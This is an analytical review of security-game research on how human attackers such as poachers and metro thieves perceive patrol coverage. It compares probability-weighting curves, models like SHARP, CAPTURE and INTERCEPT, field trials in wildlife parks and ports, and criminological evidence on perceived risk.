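In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk to play poachers. Each player placed one snare in a park of 25 cells, where nine rangers protected one cell each. A coloured map showed how heavily the rangers guarded each part of the park, and players could see the reward, penalty and exact coverage of any cell. The reward was the number of animals in the cell minus a deduction for the distance the poacher had to walk. The defender lost the full number of animals if the snare worked, so the game was not zero-sum.

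The same people played five rounds. The first round used maximin, because there were no past attacks to learn from. After each round, Kar and colleagues refitted the model they were testing, calculated a new commitment and invited the players back. Each model had its own group of players on each of four maps. Each group started with 42 to 49 people, and about 38 finished all five rounds, which took 2.3 weeks on average. Players were paid about $7.60, including $2.50 for finishing. Each map had 96 animals. One map had most of them in the centre, one had most near the edges, and two had random patterns.

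### A model in which guards attract poachers

Kar and colleagues first fitted ordinary SUQR, which is linear in coverage probability, to the first-round choices of 48 players. The weight on coverage was 2.876 on the first map and 1.435 on the second, while the weights on reward were −0.186 and −0.21. These signs imply that players preferred cells with more ranger coverage and smaller rewards, whereas the coverage weight in the eight-gate game had been strongly negative. In fact, the players mostly chose cells with moderate to very low coverage.

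A positive weight on coverage also leads to a strange plan. Kar and colleagues proved that the defender's best commitment is then a pure strategy, with each ranger always in the same cell. Yang's test for an achievable payoff, described earlier, gives a short proof. If r is the best average payoff available, the best commitment maximises

Σ_i f_i(x_i)(U_i^d(x_i) − r),

where f_i is the exponential of cell i's score. With a positive weight on coverage, each term has increasing returns: once extra coverage starts to raise the term, further coverage raises it faster. Suppose two cells both had coverage strictly between 0 and 1. At the best commitment, a little more coverage must be worth the same in either cell. But if the defender moved some from one to the other, the gain would exceed the loss, so the commitment was not the best after all. At most one cell can therefore have fractional coverage.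 With a whole number of rangers, that would mean leaving one partly idle, and increasing returns rule this out too.

This plan makes sense against the attacker in the model, who walks towards the guards, but it would do very badly against real poachers because 16 of the 25 cells would always be unguarded. The defender would lose 4 if a poacher attacked an unguarded cell with four animals, whereas maximin lost only 0.18 per attack in one of the later rounds.

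Kar and colleagues suspected that the model was wrong to treat coverage linearly, so they replaced x_i in the attacker's score with the Gonzalez-Wu weight w(x_i). The weight on coverage then became negative, meaning that more coverage made an attack less likely, and the fitted curves were S-shaped. On the first map, the curve kept roughly the same shape through the first four rounds. One reported set of parameters, γ = 2.4 and δ = 2.2, turns coverage of 0.10 into 0.01 and coverage of 0.50 into 0.69. In this model, poachers barely notice light patrols but strongly avoid heavy ones, which explains the many attacks on cells with low or moderate coverage without assuming that guards attract poachers.

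### Coverage followed the animals

The design of the first round offers another explanation for the positive weight. Kar, Fang and colleagues, in *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, a workshop version of the study, add that the poacher's penalty and the defender's reward were the same in every cell. Let φ be the number of animals in a cell, R the defender's reward for catching a poacher and L the loss that maximin allows. Maximin makes every guarded cell equally bad for the defender, so xR − (1 − x)φ = −L, which gives

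x = (φ − L)/(φ + R).

First-round coverage therefore depended only on the number of animals. For example, if R were 5 and L were 0.25, cells with 2, 5 and 10 animals would have coverage of 0.25, 0.475 and 0.65. The players never saw two cells with the same number of animals but different coverage, so their choices could not directly show how they responded to coverage.

In the straight-line model, the positive weight on coverage might mean that players were drawn to animals rather than to rangers. The model's reward combined the number of animals with the walking distance. If that combination did not match the players' own priorities, coverage was the only other feature that could represent the number of animals.

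The same problem affects the first-round curve. When a model includes both φ and w(x), and x is a function of φ, only the assumed form of the curve separates their effects. An S-shape might partly describe how a cell's appeal changes with the number of animals. The problem is even clearer for the penalty, which adds the same amount to every cell's score. No amount of data on choices could determine its weight, so the 0.3 in both straight-line fits is not evidence about the players.

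Kar and colleagues also found that predictions improved when the model treated animals and distance as separate features instead of combining them in the reward. On the first map, this cut the squared error from 0.197 to 0.103, with the curve included in both models. Kar and colleagues don't report a straight-line fit with the separate features, so it is unclear whether the coverage weight would have become negative without the curve.

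Later rounds are more informative because players saw a wider range of coverages and coverage no longer depended on the number of animals alone. The commitments in those rounds came from fitted models that also took distance into account. The curve was still S-shaped, which is some evidence for that shape. Coverage probably still rose with the number of animals, though, since any sensible plan guards the cells with the most animals more heavily.

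### SHARP and its rivals

The model that Kar and colleagues recommend, SHARP, combines the curve with an adjustment for past results. For each kind of cell, it calculates successful attacks minus failed ones, divided by the total, and averages this over the rounds to get an attractiveness A between −1 and 1. Cells unlike any that players have seen take a weighted average from the five most similar kinds. With D for distance, the score of a cell is

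(1 − dA)w_1w(x) + (1 + dA)w_2φ + (1 + dA)w_3P + (1 − dA)w_4D.

The weights on coverage and distance are negative, so past success weakens the terms that deter the poacher and strengthens those that attract him. The factor d controls how much the record affects the model's predictions. It equals 1/(5 − r) after round r, so it rises from 0.25 after the first round to 1 after the fourth.

One example is a cell with two animals, coverage of 0.25 and a distance of 4, where every first-round attack succeeded. With one of the printed parameter sets, the adjustment raises the cell's score from −0.31 to 0.82. An attack there becomes about three times as likely, relative to a cell whose score stays the same.

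Players tended to repeat what had worked. After a success, 75% attacked a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. Some of this gap may not be due to learning, because someone who always prefers thinly guarded cells will succeed more often and also keep returning to similar cells.

The defender earned significantly more with SHARP than with any other model over the five rounds, and the difference was largest in the early rounds. In the second round on the second map, the defender averaged −0.10 with SHARP and −0.18 with maximin, but −5.26 with P-SUQR, which is SUQR with the curve. Every model except SHARP did significantly worse than maximin in the second round. P-SUQR improved later, but its total passed maximin's only in the fifth round on the first map and never did on the second. P-BSUQR, which fits a separate set of weights to each attack, was the worst model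 throughout on both maps. P-RSUQR, which optimizes for the worst case among the fitted sets, eventually beat maximin in individual rounds on the first map.

The "P" in all three names stands for probability weighting. SHARP's rivals use the same kind of curve, so the curve can't explain why SHARP beat them. Another trial on the first map set d to 1 from the start, which keeps the adjustment for past results but removes the caution about limited data. This version beat P-SUQR but lost to full SHARP, so both additions seem to help. Kar and colleagues did not test SHARP without the curve or deploy a straight-line model against people, so the trials don't show how much the curve helps a defender.

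The curve may have contributed to the heavy losses in the second round. With γ = 2.4, δ = 2.2 and a coverage weight of −3, raising a cell's coverage from 0 to 0.1 makes it only 3% less likely to attract an attack, relative to other cells. With a straight line and the same weight, the reduction would be 26%. A planner who trusts the curve expects a light patrol to deter few attacks and may leave a cell without patrols. The second-round plan that Kar and colleagues calculated without the adjustment for past results left several cells with animals unprotected.

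### The metro game

The second experiment imitates opportunistic theft on a metro. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, players travelled between six stations collecting stars. Each station had 2 to 10 stars, and there were 40 in total. Two officers patrolled three stations each. A player who met an officer got no stars from that visit but faced no further penalty. The screen showed the share of time the officers spent at each station, but not their current locations. Travel used up the players' limited time, and the game had a 10% chance of ending after each visit.

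The analysis covered 167 people who passed two validation games and played four main games each. The researchers fitted each model to 70% of the data and compared how well the models predicted the rest. The SUQR models scored stations by their stars, coverage, distance and number of connections. The ones that predicted better used different weights depending on whether the player could see an officer.

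These models already gave coverage a strongly negative weight when the weighting was a straight line, so a curve wasn't needed to correct the sign. Adding a curve still improved the predictions, with best-fitting values of δ = 3.4 and γ = 1.6. The table shows the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the predicted choice rates and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower is better for both.

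| Model | RMSE | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | 0.187 | 8801 |
| Quantal response, power form | 0.180 | 8748 |
| Quantal response, power form, with curve | 0.178 | 8623 |
| SUQR, two sets of weights | 0.170 | 8443 |
| SUQR, two sets of weights, with curve | 0.164 | 8364 |
| SUQR with curve and relative rewards | 0.164 | 8362 |

The curve reduces SUQR's error by about 3.5%, a smaller improvement than switching from quantal response to SUQR. A t-test comparing the errors of the best curved model with those of the straight-line SUQR gives p = 0.43, so the improvement in predicted choice rates could easily be due to chance. The AIC favours a curve more strongly, with a difference of 79, but it probably overstates the evidence because it treats every choice as independent, and these players each made many choices.

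The last model in the table also measures each station's stars relative to those at the player's current station. Its fitted value function gives losses less weight than gains, which the researchers present as another reversal of prospect theory. But a "loss" in this game meant moving to a station with fewer stars. Players never lost stars they had collected, so the result is weak evidence about how people would react to a real penalty.

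### Where the curves cross the diagonal

Two S-shaped curves can describe quite different attackers. One way to compare them is by the coverage at which the weight equals the true probability. For the Gonzalez-Wu function, w(p) = p when δ(p/(1 − p))^γ = p/(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + δ^(1/(γ − 1))).

The table compares the metro curve with the two sets of parameters printed in the poaching paper. The last row gives the curve from the metro game's power-form quantal response model, with δ = 1.8 and γ = 0.6.

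| Curve | Weight at 0.10 | Weight at 0.25 | Weight at 0.50 | Weight at 0.75 | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching (δ = 2.2, γ = 2.4) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Poaching (δ = 1.2, γ = 1.6) | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Metro, SUQR (δ = 3.4, γ = 1.6) | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Metro, quantal response (δ = 1.8, γ = 0.6) | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

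The S-shaped metro curve underweights only coverage below 0.12 and overweights almost everything else, whereas the poaching curves underweight coverage up to about 0.4. An attacker following the metro curve would therefore overestimate the risk at a station with an officer present a quarter of the time, while one following either poaching curve would underestimate the risk in a cell with the same coverage. If both experiments measured a general feature of human perception, their results conflict over much of the range that matters to a defender.

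The two poaching curves also differ, with γ values of 2.4 and 1.6, even though both seem to come from first-round choices on the same map, where every player saw the same maximin commitment. Groups of about 45 people making one choice each are probably too small to estimate the curvature precisely.

Crossing points, where w(p) = p, need careful interpretation in a SUQR model because choices depend only on differences between scores. Adding a constant to every w(p) does not change the predicted choices, and doubling every w(p) has the same effect as doubling w_1. The assumption that w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1 sets the curve's height. If players saw few cells with coverage near 0 or 1, the curve there is extrapolated from the formula. Average coverage was 0.36 in the poaching game and at most a third in the metro game, so the middle of each curve rests on much more data than the top.

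The data are more informative about where players respond most strongly to extra coverage. The metro curve is steepest at about 0.23, and the poaching curves at about 0.40 and 0.45. The next table uses the metro weights for a player who can't see an officer. It shows how much adding 0.1 to a station's coverage reduces the odds that he chooses it over a station whose coverage hasn't changed.

| Increase in coverage | Straight-line SUQR | SUQR with S-shaped curve |
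|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 39% | 25% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 39% | 47% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 39% | 26% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 39% | 7% |

The curve makes only a modest difference to a defender choosing between coverage of 0.2 and 0.3. It matters more when the defender is deciding whether to guard a station lightly or leave it open, or whether to add patrols to a station that already has plenty.

### Does the S-shape contradict prospect theory?

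Both papers say that their findings overturn the inverse-S curve, but no solid inverse-S result existed in security games. The curves are also hard to compare across models, because prospect theory multiplies payoffs by the weights, while SUQR treats weighted coverage as a separate feature. The two models' curves can therefore differ in shape even when they describe the same behaviour.

A thief who reads coverage accurately might choose each station with a probability proportional to its expected stars. Attacks on a station with coverage x are then proportional to 1 − x. Raising coverage from 0 to 0.1 cuts attacks by 10%, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 halves them. In a SUQR model, the first change lowers the station's score by 0.11 and the second by 0.69. A curve fitted to these scores starts out nearly flat and gets steeper, as if the thief ignored low probabilities, even though he perceives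 them accurately.

In the metro game, the shape of the fitted curve differed between models. The curve was S-shaped in SUQR, but when it was placed inside the expected reward, in the power form of quantal response, the best fit for the same players was γ = 0.6, which gives an inverse-S curve. Among other differences, the quantal response model uses the projected chance of meeting an officer, which takes account of what the player can currently see, while the S-shaped model uses the officers' long-run averages. The S-shaped model predicts better overall, but that may be because SUQR predicts better with or without a curve. The metro game therefore gives little support to the claim that people's perception of probability is S-shaped.

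In the poaching data, the shape of the curve depends less on the choice of model. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), the extended version of Kar and colleagues' work, tested a score in which the weighted probabilities multiply the payoffs, as in prospect theory. This score predicted attacks less well than the weighted sum of features, but the curve was still S-shaped. Prelec's function also gave an S-shaped curve. So in this game the S-shape does not come only from treating coverage as a separate feature. It could still come from the link between coverage and animals, because changing the formula does not change what the players saw.

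Players could also produce an S-shaped curve without misperceiving any probabilities. Suppose each poacher has a personal limit, refuses any cell with coverage above it and ignores coverage below it. If most limits are near 0.4, the group will hardly react to a change from 0 to 0.2, will react strongly around 0.4, and will hardly react to further increases above 0.7. A single curve fitted to the whole group would then be S-shaped. The distinction might not matter to a defender facing the same kind of attackers in the same kind of game, but it would matter if the defender used the curve in a game with different payoffs, where the limits might change.

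An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning coverage independently of the rewards and varying the penalty. It would also need many cells with coverage close to 0 or 1, where the S-shaped and inverse-S curves differ most.

### Evidence from other risky choices

Outside security games, the inverse-S pattern is well established on average. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The average sensitivity to probability was 0.68, where 1 means no distortion, lower values mean an inverse-S and higher values mean an S-shape. Some studies reported S-shapes, but their estimates were imprecise outliers, and all of them fell below 1 after the statistical model allowed for that imprecision. For a new study of the same kind, the model gives a 99.2% chance of a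 value below 1.

Values of 1.6 and 2.4 would be extraordinary among the estimates from lottery experiments. Either they are badly wrong or they measure something different from what those experiments measured. The second is quite likely, because results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Most of the studies that Imai and colleagues collected used simple gambles with two outcomes. Sensitivity was higher when people worked through a list in which the probabilities changed from row to row, and a fair share of those estimates were above 1. A poacher comparing 25 cells with different coverages faces a choice more like that list than a single gamble with a sure alternative.

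Experience may also push the curve towards an S-shape. Imai and colleagues left out experiments in which people learn the probabilities by sampling, but they note that many of those found S-shaped weighting. They also describe an experiment in which the usual insensitivity to probability disappeared when people saw samples from gambles whose odds they already knew. Metro players made repeated visits and found out each time whether an officer was there, so experience could have affected their choices. Experience explains the poaching game less well, because the curve there was S-shaped in the first round, before the players had seen any results.

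Kar and colleagues cite three older studies that found S-shaped curves, including one on losses and one in Uganda, India and Ethiopia. The poaching result is therefore not unique, but the meta-analysis suggests such findings are unusual when people choose between described gambles.

Even in a well-designed study, the curve may be hard to recover from noisy choices. Balcombe and Fraser (2025), in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods*, point out that a wide range of prospect-theory parameters can give a reasonably high probability to either option in a choice. The problem gets worse when people differ. Both security experiments fitted curvature, height and several feature weights together, and players in the poaching experiment made only one choice per round.

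Researchers have also looked for curved weighting among defenders. Cason and co-authors asked people to distribute defences over a network that an attacker could cross by several routes, and found support for non-linear weighting. *BASCPS* (2020) uses Prelec's curve to model defenders of connected systems. Repeated play did not bring all of its participants closer to accurate weighting, although the researchers had expected it to. Defenders in these studies divide a budget between routes, so their weighting curves may not apply to an attacker who picks one target.

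No later study of attackers appears to have repeated either 2015 experiment with a new sample and fitted a weighting curve that could take either shape. *Adversaries Wising Up*, by Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues, came closest. It reran the metro game with 191 usable players, who each made at least 50 attacks, but it fitted quantal response and SUQR without a weighting curve and so did not retest the S-shape.

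The results raise doubt about using one curve for everybody. Some players moved to a new station in no more than 10% of their turns and nearly always chose the station with the best or second-best expected reward for the time spent. Others moved in at least 70% of turns and chose stations that ranked third on average. Over the 50 attacks, more players came to stay at one station, and more attacks went to the best station. Someone who keeps moving may be exploring or bored without misreading the odds. If the first metro sample contained a similar mixture, its single curve averaged over people who followed the odds closely and people who mostly ignored them.

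## Evidence from the field

*Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* reports a trial of SHARP, the poaching model with an S-shaped curve, at Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Indonesia. Wildlife security experts played the attackers, and SHARP again outperformed the other models. This suggests that its success online wasn't limited to Mechanical Turk workers. As with the online results, though, the whole model's success doesn't show that the curve helped.

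Experts know the terrain and the animals far better than online workers do, but they know poachers mainly from the snares, camps and carcasses that patrols find, and patrols find these only where they look. An expert playing a poacher may therefore reproduce the rangers' picture of poachers, including its gaps. Experts are also used to thinking about patrol coverage, and they don't risk prison or their income in a game, so they may respond to the odds quite differently from a real poacher.

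### The attackers in deployed systems

PROTECT, for ports, and PAWS, for wildlife parks, are the best-documented systems that allow for imperfect attackers, and neither includes a probability weighting curve. The US Coast Guard has used PROTECT to schedule boat patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker who computes expected utilities from the true coverage probabilities and then chooses by quantal response.

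The researchers had no record of attacks from which to estimate the noise parameter λ. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chooses almost at random and one with λ = 4 is close to rational, and Coast Guard experts advised allowing for a broad range. The researchers computed plans for different values of λ and tested each against attackers whose λ values were spread evenly between 0.5 and 4. They used the plan for λ = 1.5 because it had the best average result across that range, so the value is not an estimate of how terrorists choose.

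Coverage in PROTECT also depends on what the crew does at the target. If a boat visits a target on 40% of days and the crew's activity there would stop half of all attacks, the target's coverage is 0.2. An attacker on the shore can count boats, but he has to guess how likely they are to stop an attack. His estimate of coverage could be badly wrong even if he reasons about probabilities perfectly.

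The Coast Guard compared its patrols before and after adopting PROTECT. The old schedule had a busy day and a quiet day each week, and that pattern disappeared. A team playing terrorists judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent, and crews reported more illicit activity with no extra boats. However, the crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, and any random schedule would have removed the weekly pattern. The comparison suggests that the new patrols were better than the old ones, but it doesn't test quantal response against another model of the attacker. New York adopted the system in 2012, and the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach followed, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

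PAWS began with SUQR, in which an attacker's subjective utility is linear in coverage. Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*, let the weights differ from one poacher to another. They had no poacher data to fit, so they used data from about 760 online players, who had each played 25 to 30 games. The choices held back for testing were, on average, 1.7 times as likely under separate weights for each player as under a single set of weights. This large improvement adds to the doubts about fitting one curve to everybody.

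This first version also assumes that poachers learn the rangers' strategy perfectly through surveillance. In Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, where the researchers planned to use PAWS, some villagers tell poachers when rangers leave and where they are going. A poacher with that information knows the day's patrol as well as the odds, which is more than the model assumes, so any misperception of the odds matters much less.

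The version of PAWS that rangers used in Malaysia kept SUQR. In *PAWS*, Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) list four faults found in early trials, none of which concerns how poachers perceive patrols. For example, the software ignored terrain and sent one patrol across a body of water. After the fixes, patrols found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre over 130 km, compared with 0.57 over 625 km on earlier patrols. Fang and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers.

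### Ranger records from Uganda

Queen Elizabeth National Park has years of records of where rangers went and what they found. The records come from real poachers, but they have a serious flaw because rangers can't record snares they don't see. Suppose poachers set snares in half of the cells with coverage of 0.1 and in a quarter of those with coverage of 0.4. If rangers find every snare in the cells they visit, they will record poaching in 5% of the first group and 10% of the second. Anyone who took the records at face value would wrongly conclude that patrols attract poachers.

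*CAPTURE* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) models attacks and their discovery in separate layers. In the first layer, the log-odds of an attack on a cell are a weighted sum of the cell's features, its coverage and whether poachers attacked it in the previous period. Coverage enters this sum linearly, with no probability-weighting curve. In the second layer, the chance that rangers discover an attack is the coverage multiplied by a detection rate that depends on the terrain.

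The researchers fitted CAPTURE to records from 2003 to 2014, repeatedly using four years of data to predict the next year. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of recorded poaching above a randomly chosen case with none recorded, so guessing scores 0.5. For poaching of large animals such as elephants and buffalo, CAPTURE scored 0.75 and SUQR 0.58. For other animals, the scores were 0.74 and 0.57. SUQR had done well in the laboratory, but here it was only slightly better than guessing. Most of CAPTURE's advantage seems to come from allowing for missed snares, since it still scored 0.71 for both kinds of poaching without the part that accounts for past attacks.

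The weight on coverage was negative in every year reported, which Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues present as the first real-world evidence that patrols affect poachers. But its size is hard to believe, going from −0.7 in 2011 to −1.78 in 2013 and −17.39 in 2014. By these estimates, adding 0.1 to a cell's coverage would have cut the odds of an attack by 7%, 16% and 82% respectively. The tenfold jump in one year looks more like an unstable estimate than a real increase in poachers' caution. Coverage affects both whether poachers attack and whether patrols discover the attack, and the model has to separate the two effects using only the discoveries. If the data can't determine the size of a linear effect of coverage, they are unlikely to reveal the shape of a nonlinear one.

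### Decision trees

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues compared CAPTURE with INTERCEPT, a set of five decision trees that vote on whether poachers will attack a given one-square-kilometre cell. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cell is within a certain distance of a road. It contains no utilities and no rule for choosing between targets. The data covered 2,522 cells, and the comparison included 41 models. One set of tests used records up to 2013 to predict 2014, and the other used records up to 2014 to predict 2015.

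In the table, precision is the share of flagged cells where rangers recorded poaching, and recall is the share of cells with recorded poaching that the model flagged. The last score is recall squared divided by the share of all cells flagged, so a model that flags every cell scores 1. This score suits records in which a cell with no findings may still have had snares.

| Model | Precision, 2014 | Recall, 2014 | Score, 2014 | Precision, 2015 | Recall, 2015 | Score, 2015 |
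|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every cell | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| CAPTURE | 0.25 | 0.39 | 3.52 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| CAPTURE with the previous period's coverage | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| INTERCEPT | 0.37 | 0.45 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 3.46 |

INTERCEPT performed clearly better in both years. The gap was wider in 2015, when a change in how rangers collected data made past records a poorer guide. The trees may have been helped by the removal of about 10% of the test data. The researchers dropped these cases because they matched training cases in every feature but had the opposite outcome, and a model that closely follows its training data would get them wrong.

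The researchers suspected that poachers can't keep up with current patrols and rely on past ones, but using the previous period's coverage made the predictions worse (third row of the table). That doesn't prove that poachers follow current patrols, because rangers find snares where they patrol, so current coverage helps predict the finds either way.

INTERCEPT's trees can put thresholds on patrol coverage, slope, distance and animal density, and any of these could explain its better predictions. A threshold on coverage can represent a poacher who ignores patrols below some level and stays away above it, which would support an S-shaped response. However, confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing an example tree, so readers can't check how the trees used coverage. The researchers also didn't test a version of CAPTURE with a weighting curve.

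### Sending rangers to check

Researchers also tested INTERCEPT in the park for a month. They chose two areas of about nine square kilometres each where the model predicted attacks and rangers had seldom patrolled. Patrols there made 25 finds, including a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares. The historical average in and around these areas was 2.28 finds a month. However, 19 of the 25 finds were signs of trespassing. Excluding trespassing, the patrols made six finds, against a historical average of 2.08 a month. The infrequency of earlier patrols would also have kept the historical average low, however many poachers were there.

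Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, call that trial inconclusive because it had no control group. In their own field tests, in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, rangers patrolled areas that the model rated as high, medium or low risk. The Srepok results are much better evidence that the predictions work. Rangers there removed more than 1,000 snares in one month and found no poaching in the low-risk areas, despite putting comparable effort into searching them.

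By then PAWS was predicting attacks with machine-learning models instead of SUQR. The models' inputs included how far rangers had patrolled in each cell during the previous three months, but they contained no explicit assumption about how poachers perceive that effort. PAWS later became part of SMART, the record-keeping software many parks already use, as Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported.

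*Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) studied how poachers react to patrols, using records from 2010 to 2016 in Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls. More patrolling in a cell reduced poaching there in later periods, and poachers tended to move to neighbouring cells. This delayed response is consistent with poachers learning about patrols by encountering them.

### Odds on a screen and odds from experience

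In most of the laboratory games, players read the coverage of each target off a screen. A real attacker has to infer it from what he sees, and this alone can distort his estimate. Suppose a target has coverage of 0.05 and he watches it on ten separate days. There is a 60% chance that he never sees a guard, and if he relies only on what he saw, he will think the target is unguarded. If he does see a guard, his estimate will be at least 0.10, twice the truth. At coverage of 0.95, 60% of such attackers would see a guard every day. Most attackers would therefore treat a rare patrol as no patrol and a frequent one as a certainty, much as the S-shaped curve predicts, even if they weighted probabilities correctly.

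An attacker who starts from a uniform prior and updates by Bayes' rule would instead shift his estimates towards even odds, as the players in the COBRA experiments seemed to when they had seen few patrols. If he saw no guard for ten days at the target with coverage of 0.05, he would estimate its coverage at 0.083, which is too high. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether attackers trust small samples.

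Experiments suggest that people often misperceive probabilities. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between simple options. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked, with each press showing one random outcome, before making one choice that counted.

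| Gamble | Certain alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

The last row is closest to an attacker's problem. Most people who read about a gamble with a small chance of a heavy loss avoided it, but most of those who sampled its outcomes took it. The samplers typically drew only about 15 outcomes from the two buttons together. With seven draws from the gamble, 48% of people would never see the loss.

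Later work has tried to separate the effect of small samples from a real difference in weighting. Abdellaoui, L'Haridon and Paraschiv (2011), in *Experienced vs. Described Uncertainty*, estimated weighting curves for people who sampled the outcomes and people who read the odds. For gains, those who sampled overweighted small probabilities less, but their curve kept the inverse-S shape of prospect theory. For losses, there was no significant difference between the two.

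Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. The gap is the difference between the choices people make when they are told the odds and when they learn them by sampling. It arose mainly because people stopped sampling too early. Some gap remained even when their samples matched the true odds, and people seemed to weight probabilities differently in the two cases when one option was safe and the other risky. Someone deciding whether to attack at all faces that kind of choice. An attacker who is already committed and is choosing between several risky targets may show less of this difference.

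If attackers underrate light patrols only because they have watched for just a few days, a commitment that relies on this mistake will fail against the most careful attackers, who watch longer.

### What offenders believe about their own risk

Criminologists have compared perceived and actual risks of punishment. For *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States and asked how likely and how severe punishment was for various crimes. Their answers generally had no significant relationship with the official figures for their county. In a security game, this would look like almost complete flattening, since perceived risk hardly changes when the true risk does. But most people have no reason to know their county's arrest rate, and a burglar comparing two streets may be much better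 informed about them.

People who commit crimes learn about the risk of arrest from their own experience. Lochner (2007), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, followed young American men over several years and found that they lowered their estimate of the chance of arrest after offending without being arrested, and raised it after an arrest. In *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, Anwar and Loughran (2011) found that an arrest raised an offender's perceived risk by about 6% compared with getting away with the crime. Experienced offenders revised their estimates less, as Bayes' rule predicts for people who already have plenty of evidence.

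If poachers learn in the same way, a new commitment will take time to affect them, whereas in the standard model they know the new odds before their first visit. Suppose rangers double the coverage of a cell from 0.05 to 0.10. A poacher who visits it ten times has a 35% chance of never meeting a patrol, in which case he would have no reason to think the coverage had changed.
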